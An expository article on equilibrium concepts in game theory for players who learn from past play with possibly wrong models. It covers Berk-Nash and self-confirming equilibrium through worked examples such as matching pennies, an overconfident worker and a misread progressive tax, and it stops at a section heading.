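# Equilibrium among players who estimate one another's behaviour from past play: Berk-Nash, data-driven and related equilibria

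## Beliefs fitted to past play: the background

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its central concept, Nash equilibrium, assumes that every player has correct beliefs about the other players' behaviour. Since the early 2000s, economists have developed equilibrium concepts that drop this assumption. In these, players estimate one another's behaviour from past play, using a set of candidate models that may all be wrong, and then do what is best for them given the estimate. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a version that includes several of the others as special cases. Data-driven equilibrium applies the same idea to auctions in which some bidders must rely on public records alone.

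### Games, best responses and Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins a penny from the mismatcher if the sides agree and loses one if they differ. Players may choose at random, and a mixed strategy gives the probability of each action. A strategy profile, written σ, lists one strategy for each player.

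A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff under that player's beliefs. If the matcher believes that the mismatcher shows Heads with probability q, the matcher expects to win 2q − 1 pennies by showing Heads and 1 − 2q by showing Tails. Heads is the best response when q is above one half, and Tails is when q is below one half. When q is one half, the matcher is indifferent, and tossing the coin is also a best response.

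Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a profile in which each player's strategy maximises that player's payoff given the others' strategies. He proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that players can randomise over their actions. Matching pennies has exactly one, in which both players show Heads half the time. If either player showed one side more often, the other could profit from it, and whoever did so would then want to change.

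In *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) define Nash equilibrium in terms of beliefs. Each player best-responds to beliefs about the opponents' play, and those beliefs are correct. Correctness is much harder to justify than best response, which concerns only one player's reasoning, because it links one player's beliefs to what another player does. Fudenberg and Levine point out that neither rationality nor common knowledge of rationality guarantees correct beliefs, since rational players can still expect different equilibria of the same game.

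### The defence from learning

The usual answer is that players learn. Nash sketched this idea in his 1950 thesis, in a passage that was little known until the economist Jörgen Weibull and others drew attention to it. Weibull quotes the passage in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* by Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994). Nash imagined large populations whose members play the game repeatedly and "accumulate empirical information on the relative advantages" of their strategies. They need not understand the game. Once they know how well each strategy does on average, they use only the best ones, and the frequencies of strategies in the populations then form an equilibrium.

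Fudenberg and Levine (2016) use rush-hour traffic as an everyday example in *Whither Game Theory?*. Commuters try the side streets, find them about as slow as the main road, and settle on a route without working out the rational choices of a million others. Similarly, first-round choices in laboratory experiments seldom look like Nash equilibrium, but in many games play moves towards it as subjects repeat the game and see the results.

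The simplest formal model of this process is fictitious play. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action, adds some starting weights, treats the resulting shares as probabilities and best-responds to them. A Bayesian player with a suitable prior would form the same beliefs if they thought the opponent drew each action independently from a fixed but unknown mix. Such a player considers every mix possible, so the true one is among the candidates as long as the opponent's behaviour is stable. Behaviour isn't stable while everybody is still learning, and Fudenberg and Levine concede in their 2009 survey that the players have the wrong model of the world during that time.

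The defence therefore rests on what the players see and what they are prepared to consider. For example, a newcomer joins a weekly sale of second-hand cameras, where buyers submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays their own bid. The newcomer strips cameras for parts, so each is worth £150 to them in any condition, and they only need to know how high the best rival bid tends to be. The rivals resell the cameras and inspect them before bidding. Their best bid is about £60 on a worn camera and about £140 on a clean one, and half the cameras are worn. The newcomer bids by post and can't tell worn cameras from clean ones. With a complete record of past sales and no preconceptions, they would soon notice the two clusters of bids, bid just over £60, and win half the cameras at a profit of nearly £90 each.

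Suppose instead that the auction house prints only the sales above £100. The book then contains nothing about worn cameras, and ten more years of records would not change that, so a theory that they go for £95 fits the book just as well as the truth does. A newcomer who starts with that theory bids £96 and wins the worn cameras. Unless the house discloses losing bids, the newcomer never finds out that £61 would have been enough.

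Even with complete records, the newcomer can go wrong by assuming that the best rival bids follow a single bell curve. The curve that fits best is centred at £100, where nobody bids, with a standard deviation of £40, and more records only make the newcomer surer of it. On that curve a bid of £70 wins about 23% of the time, when in fact it wins half the time. The newcomer's best response to the curve is to bid about £100, which earns an average profit of £25 per camera bid on, whereas bidding just over £60 would earn nearly £45.

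### Models and how well they fit

A player's subjective model, or model class, is the set of probability distributions that the player considers possible. A parameter θ labels each distribution, and Θ is the set of all the labels. Below, Q(y) is the true probability of an observation y, and Q(y | θ) is its probability according to model θ. The model class is misspecified if no θ in Θ gives the true distribution, as with the newcomer who uses the bell curve. An ignorant player can still have a correctly specified class, as a fictitious player does at the start.

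People can end up with a misspecified class through a bias they are unaware of, such as overconfidence, or choose one on purpose because the true environment is too complicated to represent. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, treat both cases with the same mathematics.

To say which wrong model is the least wrong, one needs a measure of fit. The relevant one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced for telling statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. It is the average, over observations that the true distribution generates, of the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model:

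D(θ) = E[ log( Q(y) / Q(y | θ) ) ]

The logarithm is the natural one. The divergence is zero when the model matches the truth and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen. The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. If a coin's true frequency of Heads is 0.5 and the model's is 0.9, the divergence is 0.51, but if the true frequency is 0.9 and the model's is 0.5, it is 0.37.

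### Berk's theorem

Why this measure, and not, say, the plain gap between frequencies? Because it is the one that Bayes' rule produces without anyone choosing it. Let μ₀(θ) be the weight that an observer puts on model θ at the start and μₜ(θ) the weight after t independent observations y₁, …, yₜ. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting weight by the probability that the model gave to the data, then rescales so that the weights sum to one. In log-likelihood form:

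μₜ(θ) is proportional to μ₀(θ) × exp( −Lₜ(θ) ), where Lₜ(θ) = Σᵢ log( Q(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ | θ) )

The observer does not know Q but does not need to, because Q enters every model's weight in the same way and cancels when the weights are rescaled. The weights include Q here only to make the next step easier to see.

Lₜ(θ) is a sum of t independent terms, each with average value D(θ). By the law of large numbers, Lₜ(θ)/t approaches D(θ), so the weight on model θ is roughly proportional to μ₀(θ) × exp(−t·D(θ)). The odds in favour of θ over another model θ′ are therefore roughly the starting odds multiplied by exp(t × [D(θ′) − D(θ)]). If θ fits better, D(θ) is smaller than D(θ′), and the exponent grows with every observation. The weight on θ′ then shrinks exponentially, however small the difference in fit and however strongly the observer first favoured θ′.

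Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general result that, under certain conditions, beliefs end up confined to the models with the smallest divergence, even when all the models are wrong. With infinitely many models, the argument needs two further conditions, which Esponda and Pouzo set out in their 2026 chapter. The law of large numbers must hold for all models at once, and for this they assume that Θ is closed and bounded, that the probabilities vary continuously with θ, and that the likelihood ratios stay within bounds. The observer must also start with some weight near the best-fitting models, since Bayes' rule never gives weight to a model that starts with none. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to model classes that no finite list of parameters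 can describe.

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the single model that gives the observed data the highest probability. Halbert White showed in *Econometrica* (volume 50, issue 1, 1982) that with a misspecified class of models, this estimate, like a Bayesian's beliefs, approaches the model with the smallest divergence. This is because, in a long sample, maximising the average of log Q(y | θ) amounts to minimising D(θ).

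### An opponent who plays Heads half the time

Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter has an example with coins that fits matching pennies. The opponent shows Heads half the time, independently from round to round. The observer considers only four frequencies possible, 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and starts with equal weight on each. For a model θ the divergence is

D(θ) = ½ log( 0.5 / θ ) + ½ log( 0.5 / (1 − θ) )

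which for 0.6 comes to ½(−0.182) + ½(0.223) = 0.020, and for 0.3 to ½(0.511) + ½(−0.336) = 0.087. If exactly 50 of the first 100 rounds are Heads, the odds between those two models are exp(100 × 0.0668), or about 794 to 1.

| Frequency of Heads in the model | Divergence from the truth | Odds of 0.6 against it after 50 Heads in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 229,000 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 794 to 1 |
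| 0.6 | 0.020 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 2 × 10²¹ to 1 |

A hundred rounds may not be enough to decide, though. If 45 of them are Heads, which is well within ordinary chance, the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 are only about 3 to 2. Random variation in the log odds grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the difference in fit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. After a thousand rounds, the observer is therefore nearly always practically certain that the opponent shows Heads 60% of the time.

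Suppose now that the observer considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, each with a divergence of 0.144. Each Tails multiplies the odds of 0.25 against 0.75 by three, and each Heads divides them by three. The odds therefore depend only on the starting weights and the difference between the two counts. That difference is a random walk without drift, and after 100 rounds it is typically around ten. With equal starting weights, ten more Tails than Heads gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of 0.25. So the observer is nearly certain of one model most of the time, but chance determines which one. The walk returns to zero infinitely often and strays arbitrarily far in both directions, so beliefs swing for ever between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75, whatever the starting weights. Berk had already shown that beliefs need not converge when several models tie.

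### When the players produce the data

In Berk's setting the observer does not affect the source of the data, but in a game the data come from the players. The true distribution of what a player sees therefore depends on the profile σ, so the best-fit set does too, and we write it as Θ(σ) from here on.

With a correctly specified class this dependence is fairly harmless, because a player who keeps trying every action finds the truth, whatever the proportions. With a misspecified class, the model that fits best can change with the mix of actions, just as the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the points lie. Esponda and Pouzo argue in their 2016 paper that this is why even the behaviour of a single decision-maker with a wrong model requires an equilibrium analysis.

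An equilibrium in this setting is a steady state, a pattern of play that generates the very data from which players form their beliefs, so that nothing changes. In 1973 the economist Frank Hahn similarly described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead anyone to revise their theory. Nash equilibrium meets this description when players see everything that matters. When players fit their beliefs to past play, equilibrium requires both that the beliefs are the best fit to the data the play generates and that the play is a best response to those beliefs.

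Matching pennies shows how the two tests interact. Suppose the matcher is the observer with the four frequencies and the mismatcher has correct beliefs. The matcher cannot keep believing in a frequency of 0.6, because that belief makes Heads the best response every time. The mismatcher then always plays Tails, so the model that fits best is 0.25, and the matcher's best response to that is Tails. No single model remains the best fit to the play it leads to.

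The only remaining possibility is that both players mix. The mismatcher mixes only if the matcher shows Heads exactly half the time. The matcher mixes only if they believe, on average, that the mismatcher shows Heads with probability one half. This requires the matcher to put weight on models both above and below one half, and those models must tie for best fit. The models 0.3 and 0.6 tie when the mismatcher shows Heads with a probability q that solves q log 2 = (1 − q) log(7/4), so q is about 0.447. A weight of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 then gives the required average. This is the game's only Berk-Nash equilibrium. The matcher's wrong models change the mismatcher's play, from 50% Heads in Nash equilibrium to about 45%, but not the matcher's own. A matcher who knew the mismatcher's true probabilities would show Tails every time and win about 55% of the rounds.

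Players may not reach such a profile, even though it can be calculated. At q = 0.447 the models 0.3 and 0.6 fit equally well, so the odds between them wander, just as the odds between 0.25 and 0.75 did. A matcher who updates by Bayes' rule would therefore not hold the one-third, two-thirds belief for long.

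## Berk-Nash equilibrium

The matching-pennies profile just described meets both requirements, best response and best fit. Esponda and Pouzo based their 2016 definition on these requirements and stated it for games in which players may also have private information, see only part of what happens, or misunderstand how the game works.

### The true game and the players' models

The definition separates the world, called the objective game, from the players' view of it. In each round of the objective game, chance draws a state, which covers everything relevant that no player controls, and each player receives a private signal that may carry information about the state. The players then act simultaneously. A feedback function turns the state and the actions into a consequence for each player, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and consequence. At the end of the round, each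 player has observed only their own signal, action and consequence.

In the weekly camera sale, for example, the state is the camera's condition. The rivals' signals are what they find when they inspect it, and the newcomer, who bids by post, has no signal. The newcomer's consequence is the result of their own bid and whatever the auction house prints. If the house stops printing the results of cheap sales, only the feedback function changes.

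A strategy gives the probability of each action after each signal. The strategy profile σ and the rules of the game determine the true probability Q(y | s, x, σ) of each consequence y for a player who has signal s and takes action x.

Each θ in the player's subjective model gives a candidate for these probabilities, written Q(y | s, x, θ). For example, a player may know the rules and be uncertain only about how the opponents behave. Each θ then stands for a strategy that the opponents might be using, and putting that strategy into the true rules gives Q(y | s, x, θ). Fictitious play and the matcher with four frequencies both fit this case.

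Esponda and Pouzo start from the probabilities of consequences rather than from theories about opponents, because a player needs only these probabilities to choose an action. This also lets the framework cover misunderstandings unrelated to opponents, such as a taxpayer's mistaken idea of the tax schedule. Fudenberg (2024) notes in lecture slides that beliefs about opponents' strategies remain implicit, and that players may not be thinking about them at all.

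### The definition

Suppose that the players keep to the profile σ for a long time. How well does a parameter θ fit what one of them sees? The measure is a weighted version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

K(σ, θ) = Σₛ Σₓ p(s) × σ(x | s) × D(θ; s, x)

Here p(s) is the probability of signal s, and σ(x | s) is the probability that this player takes action x after seeing s. D(θ; s, x) is the ordinary divergence between the true distribution of consequences after s and x and the distribution that θ predicts. Each divergence is weighted by p(s) × σ(x | s) because a Bayesian's log-likelihood gains one term per round, and this is the share of rounds with signal s and action x. If the player takes one of two actions nine times out of ten, evidence about that action therefore counts nine times as much as evidence about the other.

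The best-fit set Θ(σ) contains the parameters that minimise K(σ, θ). A profile σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief μ over Θ that meets both conditions in the right-hand column below.

| | Nash equilibrium | Berk-Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every action that the player takes after signal s maximises expected payoff, given s and the belief | The same |
| Beliefs | The belief predicts the true probability of every consequence, after every signal and action | The belief puts all its weight on Θ(σ) |

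The condition on actions is the same in both columns. A player in Nash equilibrium believes the truth, whereas a player in Berk-Nash equilibrium believes whatever in Θ comes closest to the data that the truth generates. The same belief μ must also make all of the player's choices optimal, even if the player mixes two actions or acts differently after different signals.

The profile σ appears in both conditions, so one can't work out the beliefs first and then the actions. Instead, one fixes a candidate σ, finds the best-fit set and checks whether σ is optimal for some belief on that set. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory (2022)* apply this procedure to a researcher who considers only two models, one that overrates hard work and one that is too optimistic about acceptance after little effort, to find which work habits can persist in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo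 proved that every finite game has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the models.

### A matcher who expects too many Heads

Best fit can be a very weak requirement. Suppose that in matching pennies, player 1 is the matcher and considers every frequency of Heads from 0.6 to 1 possible, but nothing lower. Player 2, the mismatcher, has correct beliefs. If player 2 shows Heads with probability q, the divergence for player 1 is

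K(σ, θ) = q log( q / θ ) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q) / (1 − θ) )

Player 1's choices don't appear in this formula because they don't affect which side player 2 shows in the same round. The slope of K with respect to θ is (θ − q) / (θ(1 − θ)), which is positive whenever θ is above q. If q is below 0.6, the fit gets worse as θ rises from 0.6 to 1, so 0.6 is the best available parameter. If q is 0.6 or more, the best parameter is q.

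Either way, player 1 expects player 2 to show Heads at least 60% of the time. Player 1 therefore expects to gain at least 0.2 pennies on average by showing Heads and to lose as much by showing Tails, so player 1 always shows Heads. Player 2 knows this and always shows Tails. Then q is zero and the best fit is 0.6, which completes the equilibrium. It is the only one, because every belief open to player 1 makes Heads the better choice.

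Player 1 expects to win 60% of the rounds but loses every one, despite updating on the evidence. Suppose player 1 starts with equal weight on all frequencies of Heads between 0.6 and 1, which gives an average of 0.8. The average falls to 0.633 after ten Tails in a row and to 0.604 after a hundred. Each loss moves player 1 closer to certainty that the frequency is 0.6, the value in that range that makes Tails most likely. Yet even at 0.6, the probability of ten Tails in a row is about one in 9,500.

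Most people would drop the model long before the hundredth loss, but the definition doesn't allow for this. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification (2026)* points out that Berk-Nash equilibrium requires the divergence to be as small as the player's models allow, even if that minimum is above zero, and that the outside analyst, not the player, considers that all the models might be wrong. The concept is therefore more convincing for mistakes that are hard to detect in the data than for a mistake like player 1's.

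### An overconfident worker

The next example has a mistake that leaves no trace at all. It is a simple case of a model by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack, published as *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (2018), and Esponda and Pouzo use it in their 2026 chapter. There is only one player, a worker who chooses an effort a. Output is

y = (ability + a) × θ + noise

where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance one. The parameter θ measures how much the job rewards ability and effort. The worker's true ability is 1 and the true θ is 1, but the worker is certain that their ability is 2. The cost of effort is a²/2, and the worker wants to maximise expected output minus this cost.

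The worker doesn't know θ and estimates it from output. At effort a, average output is really 1 + a, while the worker's model predicts (2 + a)θ. The divergence between two normal distributions with variance one is half the squared difference between their means, so

K(a, θ) = ½ [ (2 + a)θ − (1 + a) ]²

This is zero when θ = (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is always below the true value of 1. The worker sees less output than someone with an ability of 2 should produce, and attributes the shortfall to the job.

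One more unit of effort adds θ to expected output and a to the cost, so the worker sets a = θ. An equilibrium effort must therefore satisfy

a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0

The positive solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A worker who knew the truth would choose an effort of 1.

Learning makes this worker worse off. Suppose they start with the correct θ of 1 and choose the right effort, 1. They expect an average output of 3 but get 2, so they conclude that θ is 2/3. They cut their effort to 2/3, and the results at that level lead them to estimate θ at 0.625. If they keep re-estimating from the latest results, their estimate falls to 0.619 and then settles at 0.618. Their expected payoff falls from 1.5 to about 1.43. By the same calculation, an underconfident worker who believes their ability is 0.5 overrates the job and works too much, settling at an effort of about 1.28.

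In equilibrium the overconfident worker expects an average output of 2.618 × 0.618 = 1.618, which equals the true average, 1 + 0.618. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, describe the condition on beliefs in this kind of problem as "no surprise on average". The records never contradict the worker's view of themselves, however long they keep to this effort.

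If effort varied, the data would contradict the worker's belief, and the best-fitting θ would depend on the weights in K(σ, θ). Suppose that an employer dictates the worker's effort, which is 0 in half the weeks and 1 in the other half. The best-fitting θ is then 0.615, so the worker expects an average output of 1.23 in the idle weeks and 1.85 in the busy ones, but the true averages are 1 and 2. No single θ fits both kinds of week as long as the worker is sure that their ability is 2. If nine weeks in ten are idle, the best-fitting θ for the same job drops to 0.533, because idle weeks then make up most of the data.

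### Two ways to misread a progressive tax

Esponda and Pouzo (2016) use the example of a worker who misunderstands income tax to show whether a wrong model always leads to a wrong action. The worker chooses an effort x, earns x plus a random shock, and pays tax on a progressive schedule, so the rate rises with income. The best effort depends on the marginal rate, the tax on an extra pound of income. The worker doesn't realise that this rate changes with income, and sees only pairs of incomes and tax bills.

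Esponda and Pouzo compare two models of this kind. In one, the worker believes that tax is a fixed share of income, apart from noise, and estimates the share. The best fit is the expected average rate. In the other, the worker fits a straight line with an intercept, and the best fit is the ordinary regression line. If the income shocks are normal, the slope equals the expected marginal rate at the worker's effort, by Stein's lemma.

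For example, suppose income is measured in units of £60,000, the tax is a quarter of the square of income, and the cost of effort is again half the square of effort. At an expected income of x, the expected average rate is x/4 and the expected marginal rate is x/2. A worker who knows the schedule chooses x so that 1 − x/2 = x, which gives 2/3, or £40,000. A worker who fits an average rate ends up where 1 − x/4 = x, which gives 0.8, or £48,000.

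| The worker's model | Tax that the worker expects on an extra pound | True expected tax on an extra pound | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true schedule | 33.3% | 33.3% | £40,000 |
| A fixed share of income | 20% | 40% | £48,000 |
| A straight line with an intercept | 33.3% | 33.3% | £40,000 |

The worker who fits a fixed share works too much and loses the equivalent of £800 a year, counting the cost of effort. The worker who fits a line loses nothing, despite having odd beliefs about the tax. If the shocks are small, this worker thinks that somebody with no income receives about £6,700 from the state, when the true tax on no income is zero.

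A wrong model can still lead to the right action, because an action usually depends on only a few features of the world. Here it depends on the marginal tax rate near the taxpayer's actual income, which the fitted line happens to get right. The overconfident worker, by contrast, predicts their average output exactly but chooses the wrong effort, because they are wrong about how much output an extra unit of effort adds. If income shocks were skewed, the slope of the regression line would generally differ from the expected marginal rate, and the taxpayer who fits the line would miss the optimum too.

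### Why likelihood and not payoff

Players who update by Bayes' rule end up with the parameter that makes the data most likely, even if another parameter would earn them more. In the overconfident worker's case, believing θ = 1 would lead to an effort of 1 and the highest possible payoff. But a worker who believed this would expect an average output of 3 and keep seeing an average of 2, so Bayes' rule would move them away from that belief.

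A worker also couldn't rank the parameters by payoff without trying the effort that each one recommends. The worker would then be searching over actions directly, as the populations in Nash's thesis do, and wouldn't need the model. In matching pennies, player 1 couldn't even rank the models by payoff, since all of them recommend Heads.

Fudenberg's slides prove that an equilibrium exists by giving each player a fictitious "adversary", who chooses θ to maximise the expected log-likelihood of what the player observes. A Berk-Nash equilibrium of the original game is a Nash equilibrium of the game enlarged to include the adversaries. The adversary's objective does not include the player's payoff, so θ is chosen only for how well it fits the observations. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability (2025)* studies the separate question of which models survive when people with more profitable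 models do better.

Requiring only that players get averages right can rule out the Berk-Nash equilibrium, as Esponda and Pouzo show with an example that goes back to the economist Yaw Nyarko. A monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10, and average sales are really 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. No such line passes through both points. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36 and believes that a is 40 and b is 10/3. Under that belief, both prices bring in the same revenue, 66.7, but the low price actually brings in 68 and the high price 20. Average sales over all periods are about 33.1, and the monopolist expects 32.6. If overall average sales only had to match the monopolist's expectation, the equilibrium share of high prices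 could be anything from one eighth to one half, which excludes the actual share of 1/36.

However, the case for using the Kullback-Leibler divergence is only as strong as the case for Bayes' rule. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games (2020)* defines a version of Berk-Nash equilibrium for a family of divergences, including the chi-square and Hellinger, in games with so many players that no single player affects the others.

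Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* that people can learn better than Bayesians by moving only part of the way from their old belief to the Bayesian one, and moving less and less as data accumulate. In the long run, their predictions approach the best-fitting mixture of their models rather than the best single model. Suppose a coin is fair but the only frequencies considered are 0.25 and 0.75. A Bayesian's beliefs never settle, while the partial updater ends up with equal weight on both frequencies and predicts exactly one half. Partial updating wouldn't solve player 1's problem in matching pennies, though, since no mixture of frequencies of 0.6 or more can be lower than 0.6.

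### Actions that nobody takes

K(σ, θ) puts zero weight on actions that a player never takes, so it contains no evidence about them. Esponda and Pouzo note that the definition therefore restricts beliefs about these actions only through Θ.

Fudenberg gives an example with two actions. Staying out pays nothing. Going in pays 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, an average gain of 0.2. The player considers two probabilities of success possible, 0.6 and 0.1, so the truth is among the candidates. If the player puts a weight of 0.9 on the pessimistic one, the expected payoff from going in is 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.7. The player therefore stays out, as they would with any weight above 0.2. Staying out produces no evidence about going in, so both parameters fit the data perfectly and the belief can last forever. The error comes from missing data, not a misspecified model, so this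 profile is also a self-confirming equilibrium.

The restriction through Θ can still be strong. In equilibrium the overconfident worker never tries an effort of 1, but their model limits what they can believe about it. The model ties output at every effort to the same θ, which they estimate at an effort of 0.618. They therefore expect 3 × 0.618, or about 1.85, from an effort of 1, while the true figure is 2.

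If several parameters fit equally well, a player's beliefs can also remain open about things the player sees all the time. In another of Fudenberg's examples, an urn holds four white balls, one red and one blue, and an observer is sure that no colour makes up more than half of the six. The two compositions that fit best both have three white balls, with either two red and one blue or one red and two blue. The definition allows any split of the observer's belief between these two, so the observer can steadily prefer betting on red over blue, although the two colours turn up equally often.

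Ties become common when a player has more than one thing to learn. If the overconfident worker weren't certain of their ability, many pairs of ability and θ would explain output at a given effort equally well. Kaji and colleagues study a similar case, in which output is linear in the action and a Bayesian with a correct model tries to learn both the intercept, which can stand for ability, and the slope. As the belief settles, the action varies less and less, and the data no longer separate the intercept from the slope. Under mild conditions on how the action responds to beliefs, learning almost always stops at a wrong slope. People who start with the same model and prior can end up overconfident or underconfident, depending on the outcomes they happened to see. So the result doesn't depend on the seemingly arbitrary assumption that the worker is certain of their ability.

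Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, asks which of several equally good explanations a Bayesian comes to believe. In his example, a career goes badly and two explanations fit the results perfectly. Either the person has no ability, in which case circumstances make no difference, or they have some ability and their circumstances exactly cancel it. The first explanation requires one coincidence and the second requires two, so far more combinations of ability and circumstances close to the first fit almost as well. If the person starts with belief spread smoothly over all combinations, they end up blaming their own lack of ability. Jin uses this to define a stricter concept, singular equilibrium, which allows only beliefs in the explanations favoured in this way. It rules out some Berk-Nash equilibria that rest on far-fetched beliefs about untried actions, but some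 games have no singular equilibrium.

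## How Berk-Nash relates to Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

The player who stays out of a profitable venture lacks evidence, whereas Nyarko's monopolist has plenty of it and misreads it. Self-confirming equilibrium, a concept much older than Berk-Nash equilibrium, covers the first case. It requires players' beliefs to agree with everything they observe but allows them to be wrong about what they never observe.

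If the players' models contain the truth, every Nash equilibrium is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, and every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. Otherwise, neither statement has to hold.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) require each player to best-respond to their beliefs about the opponents' play, and those beliefs to be correct on the equilibrium path, meaning in the situations that actually arise in play. They coined the term, but Battigalli and Bordoli (2022) point out in *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium* that other economists had the concept earlier or at the same time. Battigalli defined a similar one in 1987.

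In the notation used for Berk-Nash equilibrium, a profile σ is self-confirming if each player has a prediction Q̂(y | s, x) of the consequences that meets two conditions:

- Every action that the player takes after signal s maximises expected payoff under Q̂.
- Q̂(y | s, x) = Q(y | s, x, σ) for every consequence y, every signal s and every action x that the player takes after s.

Nash equilibrium requires the distribution of consequences that a player expects, Q̂, to equal the true one for all actions, including those the player never takes. Esponda and Pouzo's definition of self-confirming equilibrium lets a player hold any theory of where consequences come from. The usual definition also requires Q̂ to follow from a belief about how the other players behave. Macroeconomists sometimes use "self-confirming equilibrium" more loosely, for cases in which the players' models exclude the truth.

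*Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) defines self-confirming equilibrium for players with private information. Each player has beliefs about what the others know and about how they act on it. Together these beliefs imply a distribution of feedback, which must equal the actual distribution given the player's own signal and action. Two wrong beliefs can meet this condition if their errors cancel, and so can a correct belief about what the others know combined with a wrong one about what they do.

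In one of their examples, Row privately learns a number, which is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise. Row then chooses +1 or −1 and earns the product of the number and the choice, so Row always copies the number. Column, who doesn't see the number, also chooses +1 or −1 and earns the product of Row's number, Row's choice and Column's own choice. Row's number and choice are always equal, so their product is 1, and Column should choose +1 and earn 1 every time.

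Suppose, however, that Column sees only Row's choices and not their own payoffs. Column knows how often each number comes up, but believes that Row chooses +1 whenever the number is −1 and tosses a coin when it is +1. Row would then choose +1 with probability 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3, which matches the frequency Column sees. Under this belief, Row's number and choice have the same sign only a third of the time, so Column chooses −1 and expects to gain 1/3 on average, but actually loses 1 in every round. If Column saw their own payoffs, they would soon learn that the belief is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo's main framework excludes this example because it assumes that players observe their own payoffs.

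### Two partners and an arbitrator

Column's mistake depends on limited feedback, but mistakes can also last when every player sees every move, and they can keep players at an outcome that no Nash equilibrium produces. *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1995) shows this with a three-player game, and *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) uses a variation of that game.

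The players could be two business partners and an arbitrator. Partner 1 first decides whether to continue the partnership or dissolve it. If partner 1 continues, partner 2 faces the same decision. If both continue, each earns 1. If either dissolves it, the arbitrator, without knowing who did so, awards the whole business, worth 3, to one of them, and the other gets nothing.

Suppose partner 1 is sure the arbitrator would favour partner 2, and partner 2 is sure the arbitrator would favour partner 1. Each expects a payoff of 0 from dissolving the partnership and 1 from continuing, so both continue. The arbitrator never makes an award, and the partners never discover that they disagree. The profile is therefore self-confirming, although at least one partner must be wrong about the arbitrator.

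Both partners continuing can't be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the arbitrator would award the business to partner 1. Partner 1 is content to continue only if 3p is at most 1, so p can be no more than one third, and partner 2 only if 3(1 − p) is at most 1, so p must be at least two thirds. In a Nash equilibrium both partners know the true p, and no value of p meets both conditions. The partners also earn a total of 2 by continuing, whereas the arbitrator would have handed out 3.

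### When the outcomes must coincide

The example needs three players. With two, every outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, as Battigalli and, separately, Fudenberg and Kreps proved. This is because we can change what each player would do in situations that never arise to match what the other player expects. Actual play stays the same, and both players' beliefs become correct. This doesn't work for the arbitrator, because the two partners expect different things and one plan can't match both.

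If the arbitrator knew who had dissolved the partnership, the arbitrator could plan to rule against that partner. Both partners' beliefs would then be correct, and continuing would be a Nash outcome. A game has "observed deviators" if players can tell who departed from the expected play. In these games, self-confirming outcomes are Nash outcomes as long as each player has a single belief and thinks that the others choose independently. Levine and Fudenberg had also claimed this result for games without observed deviators, under a condition on beliefs that they called consistency. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved the result under a stricter condition.

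Requiring a single belief matters when many people play each role. Some members of a population may enter a venture, see that it is profitable and keep entering, while others stay out and never learn that it is. Everyone best-responds to beliefs that fit their own experience, but only entering is a best response to the truth. Economists call this a heterogeneous self-confirming equilibrium. In their 2009 survey, Fudenberg and Levine note that it allows further departures from Nash outcomes and that these seem to occur in laboratory experiments.

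When players move simultaneously, whether self-confirming strategies match Nash strategies depends on what players see afterwards. In their paper on Bayesian games, Dekel and colleagues identify two cases in which the self-confirming strategies are exactly the Nash strategies of players who know the true probabilities. In the first, players see their own payoffs and no two outcomes give the same payoff, so players can work out everything that happened. In the second, players see one another's actions, and nobody's payoff depends on what others privately know. The second case applies to the newcomer at the camera sale, who values every camera at £150, once the auction house publishes every bid. It doesn't apply to Column, whose payoff depends on Row's number.

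Even where the concept allows more outcomes than Nash equilibrium, it still rules some out. For example, people can't keep making purely speculative trades with one another, because somebody has to lose and will notice.

### Narrowing the beliefs about untried actions

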